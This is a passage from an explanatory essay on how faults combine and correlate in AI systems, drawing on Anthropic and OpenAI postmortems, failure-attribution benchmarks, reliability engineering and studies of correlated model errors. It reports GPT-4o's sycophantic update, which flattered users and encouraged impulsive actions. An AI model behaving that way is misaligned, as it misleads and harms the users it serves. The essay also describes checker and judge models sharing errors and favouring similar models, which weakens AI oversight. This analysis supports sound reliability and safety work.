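These scores come from single runs. When Liu repeated some configurations ten times with the smaller model, adding reflection to tools lowered the score by 0.040 on average, compared with 0.072 in the single run. The size of the interaction is therefore quite uncertain, and an interaction measured with one model may not hold after an upgrade.

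Liu concludes that the effects are mainly additive, because the sum of five separate effects explains 92% of the variance in the smaller model's scores. But tool access alone accounts for about 86% of that variance, so the fit doesn't rule out interactions that matter to someone choosing among agents with tools. Structured reasoning lowered the score of the agent with tools from 0.284 to 0.217, and reflection lowered it to 0.212. With both, it scored 0.271, whereas subtracting both drops would give about 0.145. Liu calls this three-way effect exploratory, and its confidence interval is very wide, but if it is real, testing components only in pairs would not have revealed it.

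Companies rarely have such complete data about their own failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have published three unusually detailed reports on problems that involved several changes at once, and these show how much a company can learn without complete data.

### Three bugs at Anthropic, August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain about poor answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

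On 5 August, a routing bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way the system distributes requests among servers, sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached all of its own platform by 16 September.

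The routing bug and the load-balancing change interact. If the loss is the share of requests misrouted, it is zero without either change, 0.8% with the routing bug alone, and 16% with both. The load-balancing change alone would presumably have misrouted nothing, since correct routing would have kept ordinary requests away from those servers. The interaction effect is then 16 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = 15.2 percentage points, or 95% of the misrouted requests in that hour.

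The estimate is rough because nobody observed the load-balancing change without the routing bug, and because the worst hour exaggerates the average effect. The share of misrouted requests is also a poor measure of how much worse the answers were or who received them. Anthropic's system usually kept a user's follow-up requests on the same server, so some users got one bad answer after another. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

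The second bug involved masking. A language model produces text in small units called tokens. It gives every possible next token a probability and then picks among the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on one type of chip, Google's TPU, the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates, and they added a workaround. They later found what they took to be the cause: some parts of the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so they disagreed about which token was the most probable. In late August 2025, they deployed new code that removed the mismatch, and they took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. (Anthropic dates this to both 25 and 26 August.)

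But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. The bug made a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It was hard to study because it came and went depending on which operations ran beforehand and whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools.

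The formula can describe this event in two ways, depending only on which state we treat as normal. The compiler bug has a negative interaction with the workaround, which prevented its harm, and a positive interaction of the same size with the workaround's removal. A masked fault is therefore one part of a combined failure, and the other part may be a change that everyone regards as a cleanup.

Anthropic doesn't say how many requests the compiler bug affected. It confirmed the bug's effect on Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too, to be safe.

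The third bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious syntax errors into code, and it affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September. During that period, Sonnet 4 users could encounter this bug, the routing bug, or both. Anthropic gives no evidence that the two made each other worse, so on the published facts they only overlapped. Ruling out an interaction would require testing every combination of the three bugs, and Anthropic has not published such a test.

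The overlap still did harm by making the bugs harder to find. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random variation in quality. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change.

Overlap can therefore turn into an interaction when the loss is counted over the whole incident. Suppose two faults cost $100 a day each. A team needs five days to find and repair either one alone, but ten days when both occur and their symptoms are mixed up. Together the faults cost $200 a day, so the interaction effect on any given day is zero. Over the whole incident, the loss is $2,000 with both faults and $500 with either one alone, so the interaction effect is $1,000.

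Anthropic explains that its evaluations missed the decline caused by the bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the final result can't distinguish a model that made no mistake from one that made a mistake and corrected it.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers a similar series of complaints. This time three changes to Claude Code and related products caused the problems, and the models and Anthropic's direct interface to them were unaffected.

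| Change | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line that limited the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In its tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users noticed the worse results, and Anthropic restored the higher setting.

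The deletion bug came from a change meant to make old sessions resume faster. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning so that the model can later see why it made an edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working, but increasingly without access to the reasons for its actions. The deletions also stopped the program from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

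Anthropic writes that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the total effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. This is mostly a case of overlapping faults. The three changes were never all in effect at once, although InfoQ's account of the report, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), calls them overlapping. The lower effort setting and the deletion bug coincided from 26 March to 7 April, and the prompt line arrived six days after Anthropic had fixed the bug.

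The effort setting and the deletion bug may have interacted while both were in place. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to work things out again, and at medium effort it may not do so thoroughly, which would make the interaction positive. But a model that reasons less also has less reasoning to lose, which would make the interaction negative. Anthropic has published no comparison of sessions with both problems, only one, or neither, so we can't tell.

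An unrelated change also masked the deletion bug. Anthropic had altered how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. The bug had already passed several code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

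It isn't clear whether the display change also protected customers. If customers' sessions had the change too, it prevented some of the harm, and the interaction effect was negative. If mainly the testers' sessions had it, customers were harmed as much as before, and the change only removed the evidence.

Anthropic comes closest to claiming an interaction in the part of its report about the prompt line. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any decline. The company says the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't identify those changes.

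Lines of a prompt could plausibly interact. *PRISM* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a language model that judges answers to give each of two properties more or less weight. They tested all four combinations for 15 pairs of properties. By the paper's measure, the interactions were about a third as large as the separate effects, so the effects did not simply add up.

The published evidence doesn't show an interaction in Claude Code's prompt, however. When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it ran an ablation, which means that it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one evaluation from a broader set, the ablation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If A stands for the other prompt changes and B for the length limit, removing the length limit from the full prompt measures

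L(AB) − L(A) = [L(B) − L(0)] + interaction effect

So the 3% is the sum of the length limit's own effect and its interaction with the rest of the prompt, and either could account for all of it. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) notes that ablations that change one component at a time can't separate the two kinds of effect. To separate them, Anthropic would also have had to test the length limit in the old prompt, without the other changes. It has not published that test or a test of every subset of the prompt changes.

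The clean results from the earlier weeks also don't show whether the line was harmful by itself. It may have been harmless until it was combined with the other changes. Or it may have been harmful from the start and missed by the earlier tests, since Anthropic found the drop with a broader set of evaluations than it had used before the release.

Outside evidence can show that Claude Code got worse, but it can't easily show how much each change contributed. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun to reason less and to edit more readily without first doing research. Users also complained that Claude Code handed tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, and Anthropic's report doesn't discuss this. If that contributed to the decline, there were more than three changes to separate.

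### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its ChatGPT assistant, on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

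OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, for such updates, staff often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate that model for release. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among others. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that these changes had each looked beneficial but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

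OpenAI's proposed explanation involves the reward signals used in training, which rate the model's answers so that training makes highly rated ones more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably strengthened the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. If so, weakening the primary signal resembles removing Anthropic's workaround, because the signal had been masking an existing tendency. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly.

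The changes may have interacted in training, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, but its description would also fit changes whose effects added up. Suppose each of three changes raises sycophancy by 3 points on some scale, and users start to complain above 8 points. Any two changes bring sycophancy to 6 and nobody complains, but all three bring it to 9 and many users complain. The changes then interact strongly in their effect on the number of complaints, even though their effects on sycophancy only add up.

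One change may even have done nearly all the damage. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial on its own, but its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so a change could make the model more sycophantic and still look good. The test with a small group of users didn't help much, since its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the update had trained the model to earn. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

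All the changes reached users together in one model, so users could tell only that the new version was worse than the old one. To find out why, OpenAI would have had to compare models trained with different subsets of the changes, and it has not published such a comparison.

A smaller test would still have been informative. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how instructions combine, takes the result with all changes present and subtracts the baseline and the separate effect of each change. For three changes, this requires five models instead of eight: the old one, one with each change alone, and one with all three. A large remainder would indicate that some of the changes interact, but not which ones. If OpenAI followed its usual procedure, it had already tested most of these models but lacked a measure of sycophancy to apply to them.

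## Why combinations are harder to analyse than single failures

OpenAI had a handful of changes to separate, and Anthropic had three. The refund team's 40 failure modes can combine in far more ways, and most of the combinations are too rare to measure. Tests of single components often miss the harm that combinations cause, and after a failure it is hard to tell which components contributed.

### The number of combinations

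Each of the 40 failure modes can occur together with any of the other 39. Multiplying 40 by 39 counts every pair twice, so there are 780 pairs. The same reasoning gives 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples and 91,390 sets of four. The table shows how long the team would need if it spent one hour on each combination and worked 40 hours a week.

| Failure modes at once | Combinations | Time needed | Combinations if order matters |
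|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 week | 40 |
| 2 | 780 | 20 weeks | 1,560 |
| 3 | 9,880 | almost 5 years | 59,280 |
| 4 | 91,390 | 44 years | 2,193,360 |

The order in which failures occur can matter a lot. Suppose a bug stops the shared memory from recording new decisions. If the bug appears before the old policy page starts to mislead the drafting model, the wrong decisions never become precedents. If it appears afterwards, the wrong precedents are already in the memory, and the bug blocks the correct decisions that would have diluted them.

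Timing matters for the same reason. If the team also records whether the second fault arrives in the same request, on the same day or weeks later, the 1,560 ordered pairs become 4,680 cases. Adding a tool with a single failure mode creates another 40 unordered pairs and 780 unordered triples.

### Rare coincidences and the rule of three

Suppose two faults each occur in 1% of requests, independently of each other. They occur together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of requests, or one in 10,000. For the refund assistant, that is once a month on average, and in about 37% of months it doesn't happen at all.

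To show that such a failure is rare, the team needs a long record without one. If a failure has probability p in each request, the chance that n requests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can rule out a given p with 95% confidence when this chance falls to 5%, because a clean record would then be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p for small p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100, the team needs 300 requests without a failure, or about one day of traffic. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 requests, or three months. Three independent faults that each affect 1% of requests occur together once in a million requests on average. To show that the combined rate is below that level, the team needs 3 million requests, or 25 years.

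If one failure occurs during those three months, the team needs more data, about 47,000 requests in total, to support the same claim. The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure and that the system stays the same throughout. A shop that changes its model or prompts every month never collects three months of data on one version.

Fault injection avoids much of the waiting. If the shop puts both faults into 300 test requests and none ends in a wrong payment, the two faults together cause harm less than 1% of the time. Since they occur together in only one request in 10,000, they cause harm in fewer than one request in a million. But the one-in-10,000 figure assumes that the faults are independent. If the same requests tend to trigger both, they could occur together in up to 1% of requests, or 100 times a month. Running 300 test requests for each of the 780 pairs would also take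 234,000 requests.

Measuring the size of an interaction takes still more data. To measure the effect of one fault, a team compares two averages, each from half of its test runs. To measure an interaction, it combines four averages, each from a quarter of the runs. Each average is less certain because it uses fewer runs, and the random errors of all four add up, so the team needs four times as many runs for the same precision. If the interaction is half as large as the single effect, the team needs 16 times as many runs to measure it with the same precision relative to its size.

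### Failures that component tests miss

Suppose each component of the refund assistant has a different owner, who tests only that component. The search owner checks that the current policy comes first in the results. The memory owner checks that the memory returns exactly the decisions it stored. The drafting model's owner checks the draft it writes from a policy and precedents that agree with each other. All these tests pass, but nobody has tested the state that causes the harm, in which the memory is full of decisions made under the 60-day rule and the current policy is 30 days. Neither the search owner nor the memory owner sees both the policy and the stored decisions.

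Experiments show that agents, too, can do parts of a task correctly and still get the final answer wrong. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which each agent held only part of the information needed for a task. The agents contacted the right partners and exchanged the right information but often failed to combine it into a correct answer, so checking only the messages would not have revealed the failure.

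If another company runs one of the components, the shop may not be able to inspect the relevant state. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

The failure may also give no signal when it happens. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

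When engineers notice a failure, they normally try to reproduce it, then remove one suspected fault at a time and see whether the failure goes away. This works well for ordinary software, which mostly does the same thing when it starts from the same input and state. But a language model usually chooses each token partly by chance, and one different word early on can lead to a different search, document and decision. Engineers can set the model's "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most probable token, but small differences in the servers' arithmetic can still change which token that is. Websites and other tools may also respond differently the second time.

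*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably failures recur. The researchers collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, with the temperature at zero, and ran each task three more times. On average, a rerun reproduced the same failure in 68% of cases, and all three reruns did so in only 41%. When the researchers replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and ran the system live only from there, the figures rose to 81% and 52%. In one replay, Wikipedia's server rejected a request that it had answered in the original run. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 judgements found that it had missed five reproductions, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

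Successes were even less stable. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 tasks that a system had solved, three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

Combined failures are harder to reproduce because the individual failures must occur in the same run. Suppose the drafting model misreads a particular customer's date in 10% of reruns, and the checking model misses 10% of those misreadings. By the rule of three, the team needs about 30 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the misreading again, and about 300 for the same chance of seeing the wrong refund, which requires both errors.

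Random variation can also make a useless repair look successful. In one task from Luan and colleagues, a system had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the web pages it extracted didn't contain the records. When rerun with no changes, the system produced the accepted answer, 30%, though its output attributed the figure to general historical patterns. If the team had changed a prompt just before that run, they might have credited the change.

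### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Failure attribution is the search for the component and the moment responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems on practical questions, many of which require web research. For each run, three experts identified the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their annotations.

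Language models did poorly on the same task. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On Magentic-One, a hand-built system with long logs, the best method found the right step in less than 9% of runs.

Step accuracy has improved considerably since then. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) reached 46.0% on the automatically generated systems in Who&When and 29.1% on the hand-built one. Its method uses the dependencies between steps to find candidates, then checks whether correcting a candidate would have been enough to save the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods it compares. All of those methods are still much better at identifying the agent than the step.

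Part of the difficulty is missing information. The Who&When dataset records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer could not reliably find the fault from these logs in at least 21% of the dataset's runs. They collected 220 failures with complete records and had a language model look through them, giving it the correct answer to each task. The model named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, it named the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%. When it had the complete records and could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it named the right step in 33.3%.

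Errors that had a long time to spread were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues found the step with the error in 52% of runs when it was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third.

Some studies report much higher scores, but mostly on failures that researchers injected. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by injecting one error into a successful run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution nearly saturated on the single-agent runs.

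Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed that a high score on data with injected errors need not mean a model can recognise errors. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple classifier that saw only the reasoning from one step at a time found the injected error in 95 to 100% of runs. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 58.8% of runs from one of these systems. Other models that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning text after the error. The models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which was a side effect of the injection.

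On a benchmark that mixes injected and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds of error came partly from different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a team that wants to use an attribution tool on real incidents should check how well it finds natural errors.

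Most of these benchmarks count only one fault as the correct answer for each run, even though a run may contain several. Zhang and colleagues write that several agents made mistakes in many of their runs. If more than one mistake was decisive, they label the earliest. Who&When Pro has one injected error per run, although *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of its runs have several acceptable answers. For training, *CoEvo-RSI* kept only runs with a single error. A tool can therefore do well without recognising combined failures.

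When failures combine, which component is at fault depends on the benchmark's rules. In the euro customer's refund, the drafting model misread the date and the checking model skipped the date check. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the drafting model would be at fault, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have prevented the refund. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a later checker if catching the mistake was its job, so they would blame the checking model. A tool that followed one rule perfectly would be marked wrong on this case under the other.

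*DoVer* (2025) argues that blaming a single step or agent often makes no sense, because several different changes could each repair the same failed run. We would expect this both from combined failures, where removing either fault is enough, and from cascades, where breaking any link stops the chain. We therefore can't tell from this finding how many failures are combined.

A few datasets allow for several faults in one run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks the steps that contributed to failure in 88 runs. For *AEGIS* (2025), Kong, Zhang and colleagues produced 9,533 failed runs with a method that can make several agents faulty at once. They kept a run only if the injected errors together made it fail, but they don't describe testing whether each error was necessary. Some of the runs may therefore be combined failures, while in others one error may have caused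 the failure by itself. To tell them apart, Kong and colleagues would also have to inject the errors one at a time, as the formula for the interaction effect requires.

Naming every faulty agent is harder than naming one. Xu and Gao gave 600 conversations from the AEGIS data to GPT-4.1 and asked it to name every faulty agent in each. Its answer was exactly right in 20.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% for always naming every agent. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

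### What a dependency map can rule out

Many of the 780 pairs may not matter, because many components never affect each other. In the experiment with two faults in small test programs, fewer than 1% of pairs interfered. If the team could tell in advance which pairs are harmless, it would have fewer to analyse.

A dependency map is a diagram with a box for each component and an arrow for everything that one component passes to another. Suppose each of the refund assistant's five components has eight of the 40 failure modes. Then 140 pairs lie within a single component, and any two components have 64 pairs between them. The map has six arrows:

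- from the search to the drafting model and to the checking model;
- from the drafting model to the checking model;
- from the checking model to the payment program and to the memory;
- from the memory to the drafting model.

If the team examines only pairs within one component or between two components connected by an arrow, 524 pairs remain (140 + 6 × 64), about a third fewer.

This rule drops pairs that matter. No arrow connects the search to the payment program, yet the old policy page interacts with the bug that blocks late refunds, because the bug hides the harm that the page would cause. The effects of the two faults meet further down the chain. The team can safely drop a pair only if the effects of its two failures cannot meet anywhere. No pair in the refund assistant meets that condition, since every component can affect the payment. The 524 pairs are a reasonable place to start,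 but the other 256 may also be harmful.

The safe rule does help when parts of a system are separate. Suppose the shop had two assistants with 20 failure modes each, one for returns and one for lost parcels, and they shared nothing. The rule would exclude the 400 pairs that combine one failure mode from each assistant, leaving 380.

A shared memory would bring all 400 back, because a wrong decision about a lost parcel could be used as a precedent for a return weeks later. Running both assistants on the same model would also connect them, even without an arrow between them, because one update could make both fail.

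Free-text messages make it harder to rule out pairs even where the map is complete. The payment program accepts only an amount, an account and an order number. If five of the checking model's eight failure modes affect only the explanation sent to the customer, they cannot change any of these fields, and the team can put another 40 pairs at the bottom of its list. But the drafting model writes in ordinary language, so its draft can contain a misread date, an invented promise or an instruction copied from the customer's email, and any of these may affect the checking model. Even the draft's wording can make a difference, because language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, as Reid and colleagues note.

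A team can also build a map from real runs. Luan and colleagues developed software that records each call to a model or tool and draws a graph of which events depended on which. This can reveal connections the designers forgot, such as a folder that several agents use. But the graph covers only the paths the recorded runs took. If two independent faults each occur in 1% of runs, a path that opens only when they coincide will appear in about one run in 10,000.

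## When one cause makes several components fail together

The figure of one run in 10,000 holds only if the two faults are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. If a shared cause makes both faults more likely, the dependence is positive and the product is too low. Dependence can also be negative. In an example from Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, two machines heat each other, so while one is down for repair, the other runs cooler and is less likely to fail.

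Positive dependence matters most where a system relies on backups. Zio (2025) warns in a lecture on safety assessment that dependent failures can defeat redundant barriers, and that analysts who don't quantify this dependence will grossly underestimate the risk. One of his examples is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which damaged the cables of several safety systems at once.

### The beta-factor model

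Suppose the shop adds a second checking model to the refund assistant, and a refund goes out only if both approve the draft. Each model misses 10% of wrong drafts. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of wrong drafts (0.1 × 0.1). But both models read the same policy passages, so their misses may not be independent, and the experiments by Yu and colleagues found that an error does more damage when every agent receives it.

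The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming proposed in 1975 for the backup safety systems of nuclear reactors. It divides each component's failure probability, q, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that make both components fail, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. Then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the probability that a common cause makes both components fail. The second is the probability that both fail at the same time from separate causes. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the total probability that both fail is 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%.

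If the drafting model writes 100 wrong drafts a month, one checking model misses 10 of them. If a second checking model's errors were independent of the first's, it would miss an average of one of those 10. In this system, the second model misses 35% of the wrong drafts that the first one misses, so an average of 3.5 a month get past both.

The same β does more damage to the estimate when the components are better:

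| Each model misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if β = 0.3 | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.5% | 3.5 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.3% | about 30 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | about 300 times |

More copies don't help much either. A third checking model of the same kind would lower the 3.5% only to 3.0%, because the common causes alone account for 3%. The gain looks this small partly because the calculation treats a common cause as always defeating every component, when in reality it might defeat two out of three. Nuclear analysts now mostly use more detailed probability models, which give separate probabilities to two, three or more components failing together.

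The shop can estimate β by giving both models the same 1,000 wrong drafts. If each model misses 100, including 35 that both miss, β is about 0.3. With only 100 drafts, the team would expect three or four shared misses, compared with one if the models were independent, and that difference could easily be chance. The estimate also applies only to the mix of drafts in the test. If every draft relied on the old policy page, both models might miss nearly all of them.

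A team can look for common causes before it has any such data. Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. When an update made two models misread 03/04, the root cause was the defect in the update, and the coupling factor was the underlying model they share. To find coupling factors, Rausand advises looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. For two checking models, the list could also include the same policy passages and prompts by the same author. The shop can remove a coupling factor without knowing which root cause will occur next.

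A common cause can make components fail at different times. In Rausand's example, humidity in a room damages several gas detectors, which may then fail a long time apart. So when one component starts to misread dates, the team has reason to test the others that run on the same model, even if they still seem to work.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Spare parts work well against wear because two pumps seldom wear out in the same hour. But a design fault is present in every copy of a program from the first day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that we can't simply assume software failures have the independence that makes spare hardware so effective.

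One response is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a wrong one. This works best if the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

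Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each worked from the same specification to write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

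The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults appeared at both universities, so local habits don't explain them. One such fault was in deciding whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

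However, components that share a mistake don't always fail together. Four students' programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding gave wrong results in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. A list of shared defects is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often components fail on the same input.

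One of Knight and Leveson's possible explanations is that some parts of any problem are harder than others. Varying difficulty can produce dependence without any shared defect. Suppose 90% of the shop's wrong drafts are easy to spot and each checking model misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each model misses 55%. Within each group, the two models err independently. Each still misses 10% overall, but both miss

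0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

That is nearly as many as with β = 0.3. Replacing one of the models would help only if the new one tended to fail on different drafts.

The experiment covered a single problem, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misrepresenting it. The original paper says only that the method may still work but may improve reliability less than independence would predict.

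Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that components fail independently at the extremely low failure rates the most critical software requires. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion tests without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below one in a billion.

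Interest in N-version programming had faded partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program written to the same specification. If one language model writes all the versions, though, its misconceptions may cause the same faults in several of them, as the students' misconceptions about geometry did in their programs.

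### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using different language models doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. It compared this with the rate for models that pick among the wrong answers at random.

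| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that the models are different.

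These percentages are not values of β, because they don't measure how often both models err. They matter most for a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the draft. Suppose that, of the refunds the drafting model gets wrong, such a checker also gets 30% wrong. If it makes the same mistake as the drafting model in 60% of those cases, it approves 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the wrong drafts. If the mistakes matched only at the chance rate of one third, it would approve 10%.

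The chance baseline probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models could agree on the most plausible one without sharing a defect. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both gave the true answer would also appear to share an error, which could account for some of the higher agreement among accurate models. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task with no fixed options, and the models' deviations from human ratings were still strongly correlated.

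Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

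Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of this trend. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models err differently.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. The researchers note that these are correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias, someone would have to make a model less similar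 to its judge without making it worse.

Both studies appeared in the first half of 2025, and the strongest models have become far more accurate since. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common. A checking model would then catch a smaller fraction of the drafting model's errors, even though the system might issue fewer wrong refunds in total.

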